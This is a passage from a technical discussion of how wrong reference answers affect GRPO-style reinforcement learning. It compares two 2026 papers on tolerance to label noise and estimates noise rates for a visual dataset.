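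$$\delta_- + \delta_+ < 1$$

This is an average over the whole dataset. GRPO compares rollouts within one question, and on a mislabeled question the correct answer always scores lower than the answer that matches the label. Training can succeed only if what the policy learns from the correctly labeled questions outweighs this effect.

The experiments that test how far this works are all text-only, and their results appear to disagree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some of the reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. These errors are severe because the model already tends to give that answer and is rewarded for it from the start. Even so, with up to 30% of the labels wrong, test performance in most settings stayed close to the performance with clean labels.

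Above that level, the results depended on the model and the subject. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science but deteriorated at 50% on graph problems, as did Llama. A rising training reward is not evidence that the labels are right. When Llama trained on mathematics problems, its reward rose in almost the same way however many labels were wrong, because it was learning to give the wrong answers.

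*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Accuracy kept rising when models trained on clean data. It was clearly lower with noisy data, and showed signs of collapse after 400 steps on AIME, a set of competition problems. Five newer algorithms, including DAPO and Dr. GRPO, did no better than GRPO on the same noisy data.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The comparison of algorithms includes results at 50% noise, and the first paper also found harm at that level in some settings. Training length probably matters too, since the damage on AIME worsened late in the run. Neither paper includes training on images. Errors in image data may follow patterns, such as miscounting objects in crowded scenes, and a policy could learn a pattern more easily than scattered mistakes.

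A 5% rate of wrong labels in a visual dataset is well below the rates that caused clear damage in these experiments. If only the dataset's never-solved questions were kept, 33% of the labels would be wrong, slightly above the 30% that most of the models tolerated.
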